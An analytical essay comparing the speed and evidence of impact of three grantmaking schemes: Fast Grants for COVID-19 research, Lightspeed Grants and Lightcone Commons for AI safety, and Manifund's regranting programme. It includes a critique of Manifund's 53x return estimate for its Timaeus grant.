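# Speed in grantmaking: Fast Grants, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund

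## What was Fast Grants, and what did its speed achieve?

Most funders take months to judge a grant application. Since 2020 a few have seen that wait as a problem in itself and tried to shorten it. The economist Tyler Cowen, the Stripe chief executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up Fast Grants in April 2020 to pay for COVID-19 research, and they promised decisions in 48 hours. Two later funders brought similar thinking to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Lightspeed Grants ran in 2023, and Manifund has given chosen individuals their own grant budgets since that year.

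Fast Grants, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund are all based on the claim that the same money does more good when the decision comes sooner. The weaker version of this claim is that a quick grant lets work start earlier. A lab that hears in two days can start months before one that hears in a year, and those months matter a great deal in an epidemic. The stronger version is that some work happens only if the money comes quickly, because otherwise the researcher goes back to whatever an existing grant covers, or the moment for the project passes. Testing the stronger version requires knowing what would have happened to the project without the grant, including whether another funder would have paid for it later. The usual measure of speed is turnaround time, the time from application to decision. The money arrives some days or weeks after that.

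### The wait at the NIH

Large public funders mostly use committee review, in which several evaluators score or discuss an application, usually in rounds, before anyone promises money. The founders of Fast Grants had one such funder in mind, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, their 2021 essay for the venture capital firm a16z, cites the NIH's own estimate that a decision typically takes 200 to 600 days. Applications are long and go through administrative checks, written and in-person peer review, a programme officer and an advisory council. By the founders' count, 10 to 20 scientists and officials look at each successful application.

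One reason for this is that Congress requires the NIH to seek peer review for most of its funding decisions, according to *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023) by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Another is that the money belongs to taxpayers. The economist Donna Ginther told *Nature* for *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021) that public funders tolerate failure less and so review more conservatively and rigorously.

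In March 2020, virologists who wanted to use their existing grants to study the new virus were waiting for permission. The NIH had been accepting pandemic proposals since February, but according to IFP its pandemic grantmaking did not peak until September, roughly when NIH grantmaking peaks in any other year.

### How Fast Grants decided in 48 hours

Cowen and Collison came up with the programme in a five-minute call, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023), and launched it about ten days later. They could move this quickly partly because Fast Grants used the infrastructure of Emergent Ventures, a quick-grant programme Cowen already ran at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. The founders modelled Fast Grants on American war research in the 1940s. The programme's own page, *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*,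 quotes Vannevar Bush's recollection that his wartime research committee could review a project within a week.

The application form took less than 30 minutes to fill in. Only principal investigators (scientists running their own labs or research programmes at academic institutions) could apply. They had to be working on COVID-19 already, on something that could help within six months, and to need more money to finish it. These rules meant that much of the vetting (judging whether a project is good and its people are sound) was complete before anyone read a form, since a university had already hired the applicant and the project was already under way. A funder that takes applications from unknown people with new ideas starts with far less information about them.

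Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers and from top universities and labs, then scored the applications with software the team had built for the purpose. Each gave perhaps 20 to 40 hours over the life of the programme, or only minutes per application. At least three reviewers read each funded application. They did not have to agree, because the founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers strongly supported, and worried more about missing important work than about looking silly. Reviewers favoured cheap projects with quick results. The panel passed its recommendations to Emergent Ventures, which made grants of $10,000 to $500,000.

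Fast Grants required little paperwork after awarding a grant. Grantees sent a monthly update, which could be a single paragraph, and posted their manuscripts as preprints. They could redirect the money to any other COVID-19 research. Four part-time staff ran the program, with an overhead of under 3%.

The founders had expected a few hundred applications at most, but they got 4,000 in the first week and more than 6,000 in all. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reported that by June 2020 the programme had committed about $21 million across 127 awards, most of it within days of opening. The programme eventually made more than 260 grants totalling over $50 million, so roughly one application in 23 succeeded.

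The 48-hour promise applied to the first call, which opened on 7 April 2020, but perhaps not to every grant in it. *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (Borthwick, 2022) reports that Jonathan Maguire, a paediatrician in Toronto, applied on 6 April, heard back on 16 April and received the money on 20 April. Ten days to a decision is still very fast, and two weeks from application to payment would be remarkable at most funders. For the second call, in July, the founders lengthened the promise to 14 days because, they explained, many of the obvious projects were already under way and the science had advanced enough to make closer review worthwhile.

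### What the recipients said

The main evidence on what the speed achieved is the founders' survey of their grantees. Asked how much the grant had accelerated their work, 32% answered "a few months". Another 64% said the work would not have happened without it. *Nature* reported the second figure as 67%, from a sample of 80 recipients. Neither account explains the difference.

The answers favour the stronger version of the claim by two to one, but they are weak evidence for it. The eighty respondents were fewer than a third of the grantees, and those with a success to report may well have been more likely to reply. They were also telling their funder, a year later, what would have happened without the grant. Nobody surveyed the applicants whom Fast Grants turned down, so we don't know how many of them found money elsewhere and did the work anyway.

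Earlier evidence points the other way. Cowen told Inside Philanthropy that during the first round he and his colleagues informally asked a number of applicants about their other funding, and many expected money in six months, or four if they were lucky, so they were describing a delay. The founders seem to have seen this problem. In the a16z essay they concede that most recipients might have raised the money eventually, and their best judgement is that the grants brought some quite important work forward by perhaps six months. This claim is only about acceleration, and it is much easier to believe than the 64%.

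The founders also concede that Fast Grants did not change the timeline of the vaccines, which mattered more than anything else in the response, and that many grants led to no apparent useful discovery. They do not recommend a 48-hour turnaround for all circumstances. They doubt that more reviewer time would have changed many of their decisions, but they did not test this.

### Two bets: a saliva test and an antidepressant

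SalivaDirect, a COVID-19 test from the Yale School of Public Health, is the success the founders cite most readily. In early 2020 testing depended on swabs pushed deep into the nose, and both the swabs and the staff trained to use them were scarce. A Yale group that included the grantee Nathan Grubaugh compared swabs and saliva from the same patients and found the virus more reliably in saliva, which people can collect themselves. According to the founders, the team could not get timely money from its own school, despite Yale's endowment of more than $30 billion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the saliva test emergency authorisation in August 2020, four months after Fast Grants opened. If the team had waited the four to six months that other applicants expected, it would have received its money at about that time. The founders don't estimate how much later the test would have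 come, but this is the case where it is most plausible that Fast Grants sped up the work, and where the time saved was most valuable.

The drug research took longer to produce results. In their 2021 essay, the founders reported that a common generic drug seemed to cut hospitalisation by about 40% in the interim analysis of a trial they had funded. They did not name the drug, but it was almost certainly fluvoxamine, a cheap antidepressant, because Cowen announced a fluvoxamine result soon afterwards. In that post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *New fluvoxamine results from McMaster University (and Fast Grants)* (2021), he called the grant a major investment made on very short notice.

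There had been decent reasons to try fluvoxamine. Marginal Revolution's *One marginal Covid-19 and Fast Grants update* (2020) reports that in a randomised trial with 152 patients, nobody on the drug had gone to hospital, against 8.3% on placebo. It also reports that French patients on antidepressants of the same class had died less often, and that a lab with a Fast Grant had found signs that drugs acting on one of fluvoxamine's targets in the cell might help. The founders saw only an "off chance" that fluvoxamine would help, asked for negative data as well as positive, and said they had funded a further effort.

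The big test of fluvoxamine was the TOGETHER trial, which Edward Mills of McMaster University co-led in Brazil and which received the largest Fast Grant. It began giving patients the drug in January 2021. *Effect of early treatment with fluvoxamine on risk of emergency care* (Reis, dos Santos Moreira-Silva and colleagues, 2021) reported on 1,497 high-risk outpatients. The main outcome was either transfer to a hospital or more than six hours under observation in a COVID-19 emergency unit. The trial counted observation because hospitals were often too full to admit people. The outcome occurred in 11% of patients on fluvoxamine and 16% on placebo, a relative risk of 0.68 (95% credible interval 0.52 to 0.88). That is a reduction of about a third, somewhat less than the 40% in the interim results. There were 17 deaths on fluvoxamine and 25 on placebo, too few to establish a difference between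 the groups.

This looked like a success at first, and Ontario, among others, added fluvoxamine to its clinical guidelines. But in May 2022 the FDA declined to authorise the drug. Healio's *FDA declines request for fluvoxamine to be used as COVID-19 treatment* (2022) reports that the agency thought the benefit came mainly from fewer emergency visits longer than six hours, a threshold of doubtful clinical meaning, and saw no persuasive effect on hospitalisations alone. David Boulware, the physician who had filed the request, objected that the FDA had let Merck count more than 24 hours of acute care as hospitalisation for its antiviral. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that in July 2022 a World Health Organization panel, citing three trials with over 2,000 patients, advised against using fluvoxamine outside clinical trials.

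Later trials did not confirm that fluvoxamine helps COVID-19 patients. Offord's *What's the Evidence for Fluvoxamine in COVID-19?* quotes the COVID-OUT investigators' August 2022 finding that the drug did not prevent low blood oxygen, emergency visits, hospitalisation or death. *Higher-Dose Fluvoxamine and Time to Sustained Recovery in Outpatients With COVID-19* (Stewart, Rebolledo and colleagues, 2023) reports on the NIH's ACTIV-6 trial, which gave 100 mg twice daily, the same dose as TOGETHER. Among 1,175 patients, the median recovery time was ten days with or without the drug. Fourteen people on fluvoxamine and 21 on placebo needed urgent or hospital care, a hazard ratio of 0.69. That is almost exactly the size of the TOGETHER effect, but with so few events the credible interval ran from 0.27 to 1.21, so the result can neither confirm the effect nor rule it out. A later review, *A systematic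 review and meta-analysis, investigating dose and time of fluvoxamine treatment*, disputes that the drug should be judged by recovery time.

Fast Grants probably paid for a good trial of a drug that helps modestly or not at all. The trial was cheap, and Mills told The Hospitalist that testing nine interventions had cost less than $8 million in total. The result came out in August 2021, and the FDA authorised Pfizer's antiviral Paxlovid that December. Mills said in The Medical Republic's *Antidepressants giving covid the blues* that after that, fluvoxamine was not that relevant where people could get Paxlovid. In rich countries, a repurposed pill therefore had only a few months to be useful, and a year's wait for a funding decision would have used them up. But the founders' most promising interim figure was smaller at publication and did not persuade the main regulators, so anyone who scored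 the programme in mid-2021 would have scored it too high.

### Fast money, slow approvals

TOGETHER was in some ways the exception. The founders funded a number of drug trials in the United States and were disappointed that very few took place. They mainly blame the institutional review boards, the university committees that must approve research on human subjects, which worked at close to their usual pace. University safety departments were also often slow to clear laboratory work. But Bert Vogelstein's team at Johns Hopkins began testing a blood-pressure drug within two months of its grant, according to The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants*.

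Shortening a funding decision from 200 days to two speeds up a project only to the extent that the project is waiting for money. A lab with frozen samples and idle staff usually is. A clinical trial also needs ethics approval and willing patients, so a grant that arrives early may go unspent for a while. The founders give two estimates of how much the grants accelerated work, a "few months" from a survey and six months from their own judgment. Both rest on people's impressions of when work progressed, and nobody has published start dates for the funded projects as a group.

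### The critics

By 2023 Fast Grants had become a model for other technology donors, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported doubts from people who study science and its funding. Some questioned whether the idea was new. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has made rapid grants since 1990 and exploratory grants since 2009, capped at $200,000 and $300,000 respectively, by skipping outside review. IFP found that these grants usually reach researchers in under a month, and that the NSF used them for almost all of the more than 800 pandemic grants, worth $140 million, that it made in 2020. Fast Grants was faster but operated on a smaller scale. Its founders wrote in 2021 that they had picked the most obvious bets and that only the mechanism for funding them was unusual. The NSF's record makes even the mechanism look less unusual, but it also supports the broader point that review can be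 much shorter.

The historian Eric John Abrahamson compared the founders to Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller, who also set out to remake the institutions of science. The sociologist David Peterson was more hostile, calling massive grants to individuals "deeply problematic". Scientists he had talked to felt that donors saw science as one more industry to disrupt, like taxicabs, and had little grasp of how much its fields differ. The underlying worry is that a handful of rich people will steer public knowledge. The founders' best answer is in their earlier essay, where they also object to concentration. They argue that American science funding is a monoculture and would gain from more kinds of funder. They also credit the NIH with much of the basic science behind the vaccines, which suggests they don't want to sweep the existing system away. At fifty million dollars, about a thousandth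 of the NIH's yearly budget, Fast Grants alone could not steer much. Who should choose what gets funded is still an open question, and it gets harder as donors give more.

Another complaint is that hurried reviewers favour famous names. InfluenceWatch reports that critics feared quick review would be less rigorous and would overlook young scientists. The founders say they gave no formal weight to an applicant's institution and were surprised that a large fraction of the grants went to people at the top twenty universities. They add that many of these people had little or no other funding when they applied. That helps justify those grants, but it does not show that the reviewers ignored where applicants worked.

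Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, likes the new donors' willingness to experiment, but he objects that reformers of science tend to act on good intentions "without good evidence" of whether their reforms worked. The Chronicle reports Collison's view that nobody can know whether there is a better way to fund science until more experiments get under way. Nosek's argument is the stronger one, at least for Fast Grants. The founders had reviewers' scores for thousands of applications. If they had followed the ones that narrowly missed funding, they could have learned how many of those projects went ahead anyway and how much later. That would cover most of what matters in judging the value of their speed.

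## How fast was Lightspeed Grants, and what came after it?

Lightspeed Grants opened in June 2023 with $5 million for projects that might change humanity's long-run future, and most of its grants went to AI safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, ran the programme under Oliver Habryka. The main funder was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who was already giving money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Habryka described Lightspeed as a kind of spin-off from SFF and a way to make different methods of distributing Tallinn's money compete.

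### Why Habryka wanted faster answers

Habryka had been a grantmaker for more than five years, at SFF and at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes many small grants for AI safety. He argued from experience that applicants to existing funders could wait months for an answer, often with no news, and that organisations unsure of their funding had to plan for both outcomes.

The wait also slows down small experiments. Suppose a group wants a month's funding to try an idea, and more if the idea works. If each application takes three months, the trial ends after four months and the full project can't begin until after seven. The delay is the same for a $5,000 grant as for a $500,000 one, so it hurts small projects most.

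Habryka's other complaint was about funder chicken, the delay caused by each donor waiting to see whether another will pay first. Investors want to get into a good company early because the same money buys a larger share. Donors have the opposite incentive, because if someone else pays for a project they like, they can spend their own money on something only they care about.

Habryka did not quantify any of these problems, and part of his argument supports punctuality more than speed. A funder who always answered on the promised day would remove much of the uncertainty, even if that day were far off. When Lightspeed launched, one prospective applicant complained that funders in this field often missed their own deadlines and left applicants to bear the strain. Habryka thought the criticism was fair. The argument about experiments is harder to address without faster decisions.

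### The full round and the S-Process

Applicants could ask for between $5,000 and $5 million, and the form was meant to take one or two hours. Habryka's team held weekly sessions where people could fill it in together, because he had seen nervous applicants spend far longer than they needed to. Individuals could apply without the backing of a charity.

About five evaluators then judged the applications. Lightcone chose the evaluators with the funders, partly for their general reasoning and partly because they knew many of the applicants or their referees. This was still committee review, but Habryka promised answers around the start of August, 30 to 60 days after people applied. His eventual goal was to answer most people in two weeks. A member of his team thought "lightspeed" should mean about 24 hours and suggested the name "Quite Fast Grants".

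To turn the evaluators' opinions into one set of grants, Lightspeed used the S-Process, a method developed for SFF. Each evaluator draws a curve for each project, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The first $50,000 for a researcher might be worth a lot, for example, and the next $50,000 much less. The curves together give the order in which that evaluator would hand out money. Each funder decides how much money each evaluator gets to allocate, and the software then takes four steps:

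1. It works out what each evaluator would fund with that budget if nobody else were taking part.
2. Where several evaluators have funded the same part of a project's budget, it refunds the surplus. If four evaluators each give one group $1,000, the group gets $1,000 in total and each evaluator gets $750 back.
3. Each evaluator's refund goes to the next projects in that evaluator's order, regardless of what the others are doing with theirs.
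4. The software repeats these steps until the refunds reach zero or become very small.

In the example, each evaluator pays $250, leaving $3,000 for other things. Evaluators have less reason to play funder chicken when backing a popular project costs them only a share of its price, but they still have some. If one of the four doesn't back the group, the other three pay about $333 each, and the one who held back has an extra $250 for other projects. Habryka himself called some of the method's assumptions "somewhat dubious". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in SFF's process four times, concedes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game it a little, but he thinks it would be obvious if they did.

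The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that, in its own rounds, the method tends to fund projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. This resembles Fast Grants' preference for strong individual support. The method also makes the last stage of a round quick, since the software can recalculate everything when a ranking or a budget changes. But people still have to read the applications, and no applicant gets an answer from the round until the evaluators have finished.

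### The 14-day route

Lightspeed offered "venture grants", which a single person could make before the round ended, to applicants who couldn't wait. Applicants ticked a box and explained the urgency, and Habryka promised them a response within 14 days. Lightspeed had no grantors of its own for this yet, so it borrowed SFF's, who already had personal budgets for similar grants that SFF calls "speculation grants".

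The round's evaluators would later judge each advance grant, and the grantor's future budget would depend on how much value they saw in it. This gives advance grantors a reason to choose carefully even though nobody checks their decisions beforehand.

### Promise and delivery

Applications closed on 6 July 2023. On 29 July the organisers emailed everyone who had asked for both the fast route and the full round, more than 200 people, to say the period for advance grants had ended. Any grant would now come through the full round, probably with a decision on 14 August and money by the end of that month.

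Some applicants may have received advance grants before then. But everyone who got the email had applied at least 23 days earlier, so Lightspeed had broken its 14-day promise to anyone still waiting. Habryka had been fairly confident of keeping it, though he worried that this might mean rejecting a lot of people. Instead, these applicants were put in the slower queue. The most likely reason for the delay is that Lightspeed had too few grantors. Habryka had warned that capacity for advance grants was limited, and about a third of all applicants wanted one.

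The full round did better. At least one decision email seems to have gone out on 8 August, 33 days after the deadline and about nine weeks after applications opened. Habryka mentioned that date months later to an applicant with a plan to monitor wastewater in Nigeria, who had heard nothing because the email had bounced. Even if decisions went out on the later date of 14 August, someone who applied at the deadline would have waited 39 days, and only those who applied before mid-June would have waited more than 60. According to the website of Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka launched later, the average wait for a charitable grant is six months or more. The figure is unsourced, but if it is even roughly right, Lightspeed was several times faster.

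### Who got the money

Lightspeed received about 600 requests, totaling around $150 million at the amounts applicants normally asked for and $350 million at the most they could use. Habryka found $15–20 million in grants that met his usual standards at SFF and LTFF, and guessed that he could have found another $5–10 million with more time.

The evaluators recommended $9.62 million in grants, nearly twice the planned budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists grants to 95 recipients, or about one request in six, compared with one in 23 at Fast Grants. The largest was $493,000 for Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group, and about half were under $55,000. Lightspeed could still pay for only half to two-thirds of what Habryka alone thought worth funding, so a lack of money limited it more than a lack of reviewers' time.

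The money came in two tranches. The listed grants add up to about $5.7 million for 68 recipients in the first and $3.95 million in the second, which topped up many of those grants and added 27 recipients. The first tranche is close to the original $5 million, so Tallinn may well have put in more after seeing the results, as the process allowed. If so, the recipients in the second tranche probably waited longer than the August timetable implied.

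Lightspeed and SFF also avoided paying twice for the same work. Their evaluators worked separately at the same time, but Lightspeed settled its amounts first and SFF took them into account. Lightspeed didn't pay out about $450,000 of the $9.62 million because advance grants from the SFF side had already covered it. One such grant gave $885,000 to the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, which trains new AI safety researchers, while the two rounds together recommended about $346,000. The programme was still to keep the full advance grant, so the early decision made a large difference to its funding, though this doesn't tell us which amount was better judged.

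There is little public information about most of these projects. For 68 of the 95 recipients, SFF's list gives the purpose only as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement", and no such announcement seems to have followed. That leaves only a name and an amount, so it is hard to find out what the grants led to. Fast Grants, by contrast, surveyed its recipients.

### Why there was no second round

Habryka had meant to run more rounds, using his own advance grantors and departing further from SFF's process. At one point, a prediction market put the chance of another round at 17% by February 2024 and 30% by the end of that year. No further rounds took place, and Habryka doesn't seem to have explained why in public.

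Lightspeed clearly had plenty of good applications, but it may have had few funders besides Tallinn. Habryka hoped to attract donors who had recently become worried about AI, and one supporter guessed that an organised effort could raise at least $10 million. SFF's list attributes all of the Lightspeed grants to Tallinn. SFF calls him the largest funder, so there may have been others, but it names none. If he was nearly the only one, Lightspeed had become a second way to distribute money that SFF could already distribute, and it had barely tested its remedy for funder chicken, which matters only when there are several independent donors.

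### Lightcone Commons

Habryka returned to the idea in July 2026 with Lightcone Commons, a platform where any number of funders can share applications and evaluators. This time there were several large donors, including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who has funded much of the work in AI safety. LTFF and the ARM Fund each planned to contribute about $2 million. Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, and two-fifths of that fee goes to the evaluators they follow.

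The platform still uses the S-Process, but funders now split costs in proportion to their budgets for the round. If one would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays anything above that. Funders can see the applications and almost all of the evaluations before committing anything. In the launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka also wrote that funders can't veto projects that others want to fund.

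Each round now risks a delay at the end, though, because funders can change their budgets and rankings in response to one another, and the round closes only when everyone approves their own final grants. If the changes keep going back and forth, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove a funder. Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, is glad that evaluators no longer have to engage with every application. SFF requires this of its evaluators, and he found the process there slow and overloaded.

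Lightcone Commons is slower than Lightspeed was for someone who applies in the ordinary way. It holds rounds every three months, and applications close two months before the recommendations come out. Someone who applied just before the first deadline, 22 August 2026, could expect an answer around 22 October. Someone who applied the day after would wait until about 22 January, five months later. Lightspeed's planned wait was one to two months, but there was only one chance to apply, so a regular timetable is more useful to a group that has its idea after a deadline has passed.

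Speed therefore depends on the advance grants, which Lightcone Commons calls "direct grants". A funder gives a trusted person a budget from which they can pay a project at once. If the grant is $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. The project gets its money months earlier, and the grantor can use the same money again. If the round awards nothing, the grantor's budget is not repaid, although funders may refund part of the grant when a project only just missed out. To keep making grants, a grantor has to predict fairly well what the slower evaluators will like. This could discourage grants to the odd projects that an independent grantor is well placed to find, unless funders also reward unusual choices that turn out well.

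Funders can review each advance grant themselves, have staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out immediately. Habryka kept these grants limited in the first round. In later rounds, he wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. Lightspeed had the same goal but missed it for many of its urgent applicants. Repaying the grantors should help, because their budgets no longer run out after one good set of grants, but they still need time to read applications.

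The first round's grants were final by mid-November 2026, when the Lightcone Commons website offered a report on them. The decisions missed the October date by less than a month, if at all. Before the funders had settled their budgets, Habryka expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Successful applicants could expect their money within a month of the decision, but Lightcone would bar funders from future rounds only if they took more than two months to send it, so some payments may still be outstanding in December. The public record may again be uneven, since each funder and evaluator can decide whether to publish their choices, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply* page.

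## How does Manifund fund projects within days?

Manifund's regranting programme has no rounds and no panel. Each regrantor has a budget and can recommend a grant alone. SFF's advance grants work similarly, but Manifund's regrantors are not judged later by a round's evaluators. Donors can, however, give more money to regrantors whose grants they like.

### The Future Fund's experiment

Austin Chen, who founded Manifund in 2023, had already benefited from regranting. His previous company, the prediction market Manifold, began its first investment round with an offer from a regrantor at the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In its launch announcement, Manifund credited the Future Fund with pioneering regranting.

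In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to recommend grants from. Its staff screened recommendations mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved them within 72 hours. One grant went to Braden Leach, a law student with an offer from a law firm. A regrantor had read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and proposed paying him to work on biosecurity instead. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, before he had to answer the firm. The fund reported that by mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, but more than half of the regrantors had made none.

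FTX collapsed that November, and the Future Fund ended with it. The collapse also disrupted other funders in the field, and applicants waited even longer. In May 2023, Chen's team met an anonymous donor who had liked the Future Fund's scheme and wanted to put $1.5 million into a similar one.

### From a conversation to a bank transfer

Manifund started with 14 unpaid regrantors, whose budgets ranged from $50,000 to $400,000. A grant usually begins with a conversation. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Ethan Perez told one of the regrantors, Leopold Aschenbrenner, that projects he was mentoring were badly short of computing credits. A couple of days later Aschenbrenner recommended $200,000 and posted his reasons on Manifund's site, as every regrantor must. He respected Perez, thought the research worthwhile and saw a lot of value in ending the shortage quickly. According to Manifund's review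 of its first year, he added another $200,000 two months later, after seeing what the group had done with the first grant.

Once a regrantor recommends a grant, Manifund's staff check that it is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. They can veto any grant, but Manifund promises to "strongly defer" to the regrantor's judgement, so one person, the regrantor, does nearly all the vetting. Staff check more closely only when regrantors fund their own projects. The money then goes into the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it.

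Sending the money can be harder than it sounds. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that "sending money is terrible" after running his own grants programme in 2021, and Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* quotes him with some sympathy. Manifund already has charitable status, standard grant agreements and a way to pay individuals without the backing of a charity, so a regrantor doesn't have to arrange these.

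In 2023, Manifund expected the whole process to take less than two weeks after the first conversation. By 2025, it said it could get money into a grantee's bank account within a week of a recommendation when necessary. That includes payment, which turnaround times normally leave out, but not the time an applicant spends looking for a willing regrantor. Manifund doesn't seem to have published actual waiting times, and its public list of grants gives only the month of each one.

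### Small grants, and some slow regrantors

In the 2025 programme, 13 regrantors gave away about $2 million. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants for that cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. About half were for $5,000 or less and three-quarters for $10,000 or less. Many paid for things like a trip to a conference or a few months of someone's time. Longview Philanthropy, a much larger funder, rarely considers grants under $200,000.

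One exception was the largest recipient, the research group Forethought, which got $365,000 from five regrantors. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had asked the group to apply, gave $200,000 of that. Since 2023 the regranting programme has given out about $5.2 million. By comparison, the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 alone.

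Regrantors can decide quickly, but they may put off deciding. In 2023 five of them had budgets of up to about $400,000 each, and most of the five had demanding jobs. Until the last weeks of the year, it looked as though much of their money would go unspent. Then several recommended so much funding at once that Manifund ran out of budget and had to refuse two grants it would otherwise have approved. Manifund conceded that the best opportunities were unlikely to have all appeared in December, so some of these projects could probably have been funded earlier. Spending was more even in the 2025 cycle. The busiest month, February 2026, accounted for under a fifth of the total, and nearly all of that month's money went to Forethought.

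### The applicants nobody picks

Anyone can post a project on Manifund's site, where a regrantor or a member of the public may fund it. In 2023, people posted 150 projects and Manifund made 54 grants. Even if every grant had gone to a posted project, almost two-thirds of the posted projects would have received nothing. The true share was probably closer to three-quarters, because regrantors had started 16 of the funded projects themselves. Manifund found that regrantors generally preferred to start projects themselves.

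One critic complained that Manifund's site doesn't make clear to applicants how hard it is to get funded, or that quite possibly nobody with a budget will evaluate their application. Manifund replied that its bar for significant funding is about as high as other AI safety funders', but that those funders don't make their unfunded applications public. It also thought that people could get a good idea of the odds by browsing the homepage. The critic looked again and estimated by eye that about two-thirds of the open projects were unfunded. That was better than the critic had expected, but they still wanted Manifund to publish the percentages where people apply.

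Manifund is right that a posted project has a better chance of getting at least some money than an application to Lightspeed or Fast Grants had, though sometimes only a token amount. But its reply doesn't address the other half of the complaint. A panel has to read an application before turning it down, whereas a project can sit on Manifund without any regrantor looking at it, and its author can't tell whether someone considered the idea and disliked it. The promise of a decision in days is therefore worth most to people a regrantor already knows.

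### Timaeus

Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, an AI safety research group that began as a six-month project. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland posted a plan on the site to study developmental interpretability, an approach to understanding neural networks by watching how their internal structure forms during training. By August he had $143,200 from four regrantors. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave the first $100,000. Marcus Abramovitch, Ryan Kidd and Rachel Weinberg followed, Kidd and Weinberg partly because Hubinger had endorsed the project.

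Hubinger had mentored Hoogland and knew how good he was. In *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), Jesse Richardson of Manifund calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting, since a donor who trusts Hubinger benefits from what he knows privately. The grant therefore owed at least as much to Hubinger's information as to any saving of time. The regrantors did hesitate over Timaeus. Chen remembers a bout of funder chicken, because everyone thought it was obviously good but nobody was sure whose budget should pay. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* mentions that Weinberg considered a dominance assurance contract, a kind of pledge drive that pays backers a bonus if it misses its target.

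Timaeus announced its launch in October 2023 and received about $455,000 through SFF later that autumn. Coefficient Giving gave it grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit that also took in researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. A month later Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

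That grant was also fairly quick, taking six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. A large funder can evidently move fast, at least with people it has funded before.

### The 53x calculation

Manifund has tried to work out what its regrant would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up and donors had been investors. About half of Resolution's founding team seems to have come from Timaeus, but Manifund credits Timaeus with only 20% of the new money, to be conservative. The calculation is then:

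- 20% of $160 million is $32 million.
- Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and $32 million divided by $599,700 is about 53.
- The regrantors' $143,000, multiplied by 53, is about $7.6 million.

By this estimate, one early grant would more than pay back the $5.2 million that the regranting programme has ever spent. Manifund says it assumes that each year's donations count as a single funding round and that each round sells the same share of the organisation.

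Manifund doesn't mention that the second assumption would shrink the first backers' stake, because a start-up's earlier investors own a smaller part of it each time it sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds, the first backers would have kept about half of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The return would then fall from 53x to 27x, and the regrant would be worth $3.9 million, less than the programme has cost.

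Only $108 million of Resolution's $160 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. If we count only the firm part and ignore dilution, the return is 36x and the programme just about breaks even. The 20% credited to Timaeus is also a guess. With the full $160 million, crediting it with 10% gives a return of 27x, and crediting it with the 50% that a headcount suggests gives 133x.

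The main weakness of Manifund's calculation is that it measures money raised rather than good done, and better inputs would not fix that. A start-up's share price reflects what buyers expect the company to earn, whereas the $160 million is a cost that one donor has agreed to bear because it thinks the research is worth trying. Resolution describes its work as a set of bets, all of which could fail, and the calculation would still give 53x if they did.

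Manifund also picked this case after the fact. That is partly fair, because Manifund is arguing that one great success can make up for many failures, as in venture capital. But a funder that looks back for the grantee that later raised the most money will always find an impressive one, whether or not it chose well.

The calculation also gives the early donors their full share of the credit, as though the later money depended on them. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably, but not certainly, have got its other funding anyway. Hoogland said the regrant let the group start "months earlier", and he was fairly sure that its public endorsements helped to win over SFF. He was speaking about his own funder, but his account fits the dates, since SFF's money came a few months after Manifund's. The most likely benefit is therefore a head start of a few months and somewhat better odds with the next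 funder. That is a good result for $143,000, and close to the more cautious claims made by the founders of Fast Grants.

### Five weeks of Robert Long's time

A much smaller grant is better evidence for the stronger claim that some work happens only if the money comes quickly. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker learned that Robert Long, a leading expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, had research ideas he could pursue at an AI company if it gave him a desk and access to its models. Long wasn't sure whether he should even ask. Becker found this "preposterous" and gave him $7,200, enough to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs.

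A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems. Manifund reports that Eleos has since raised more than $2 million and carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of frontier models, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch".

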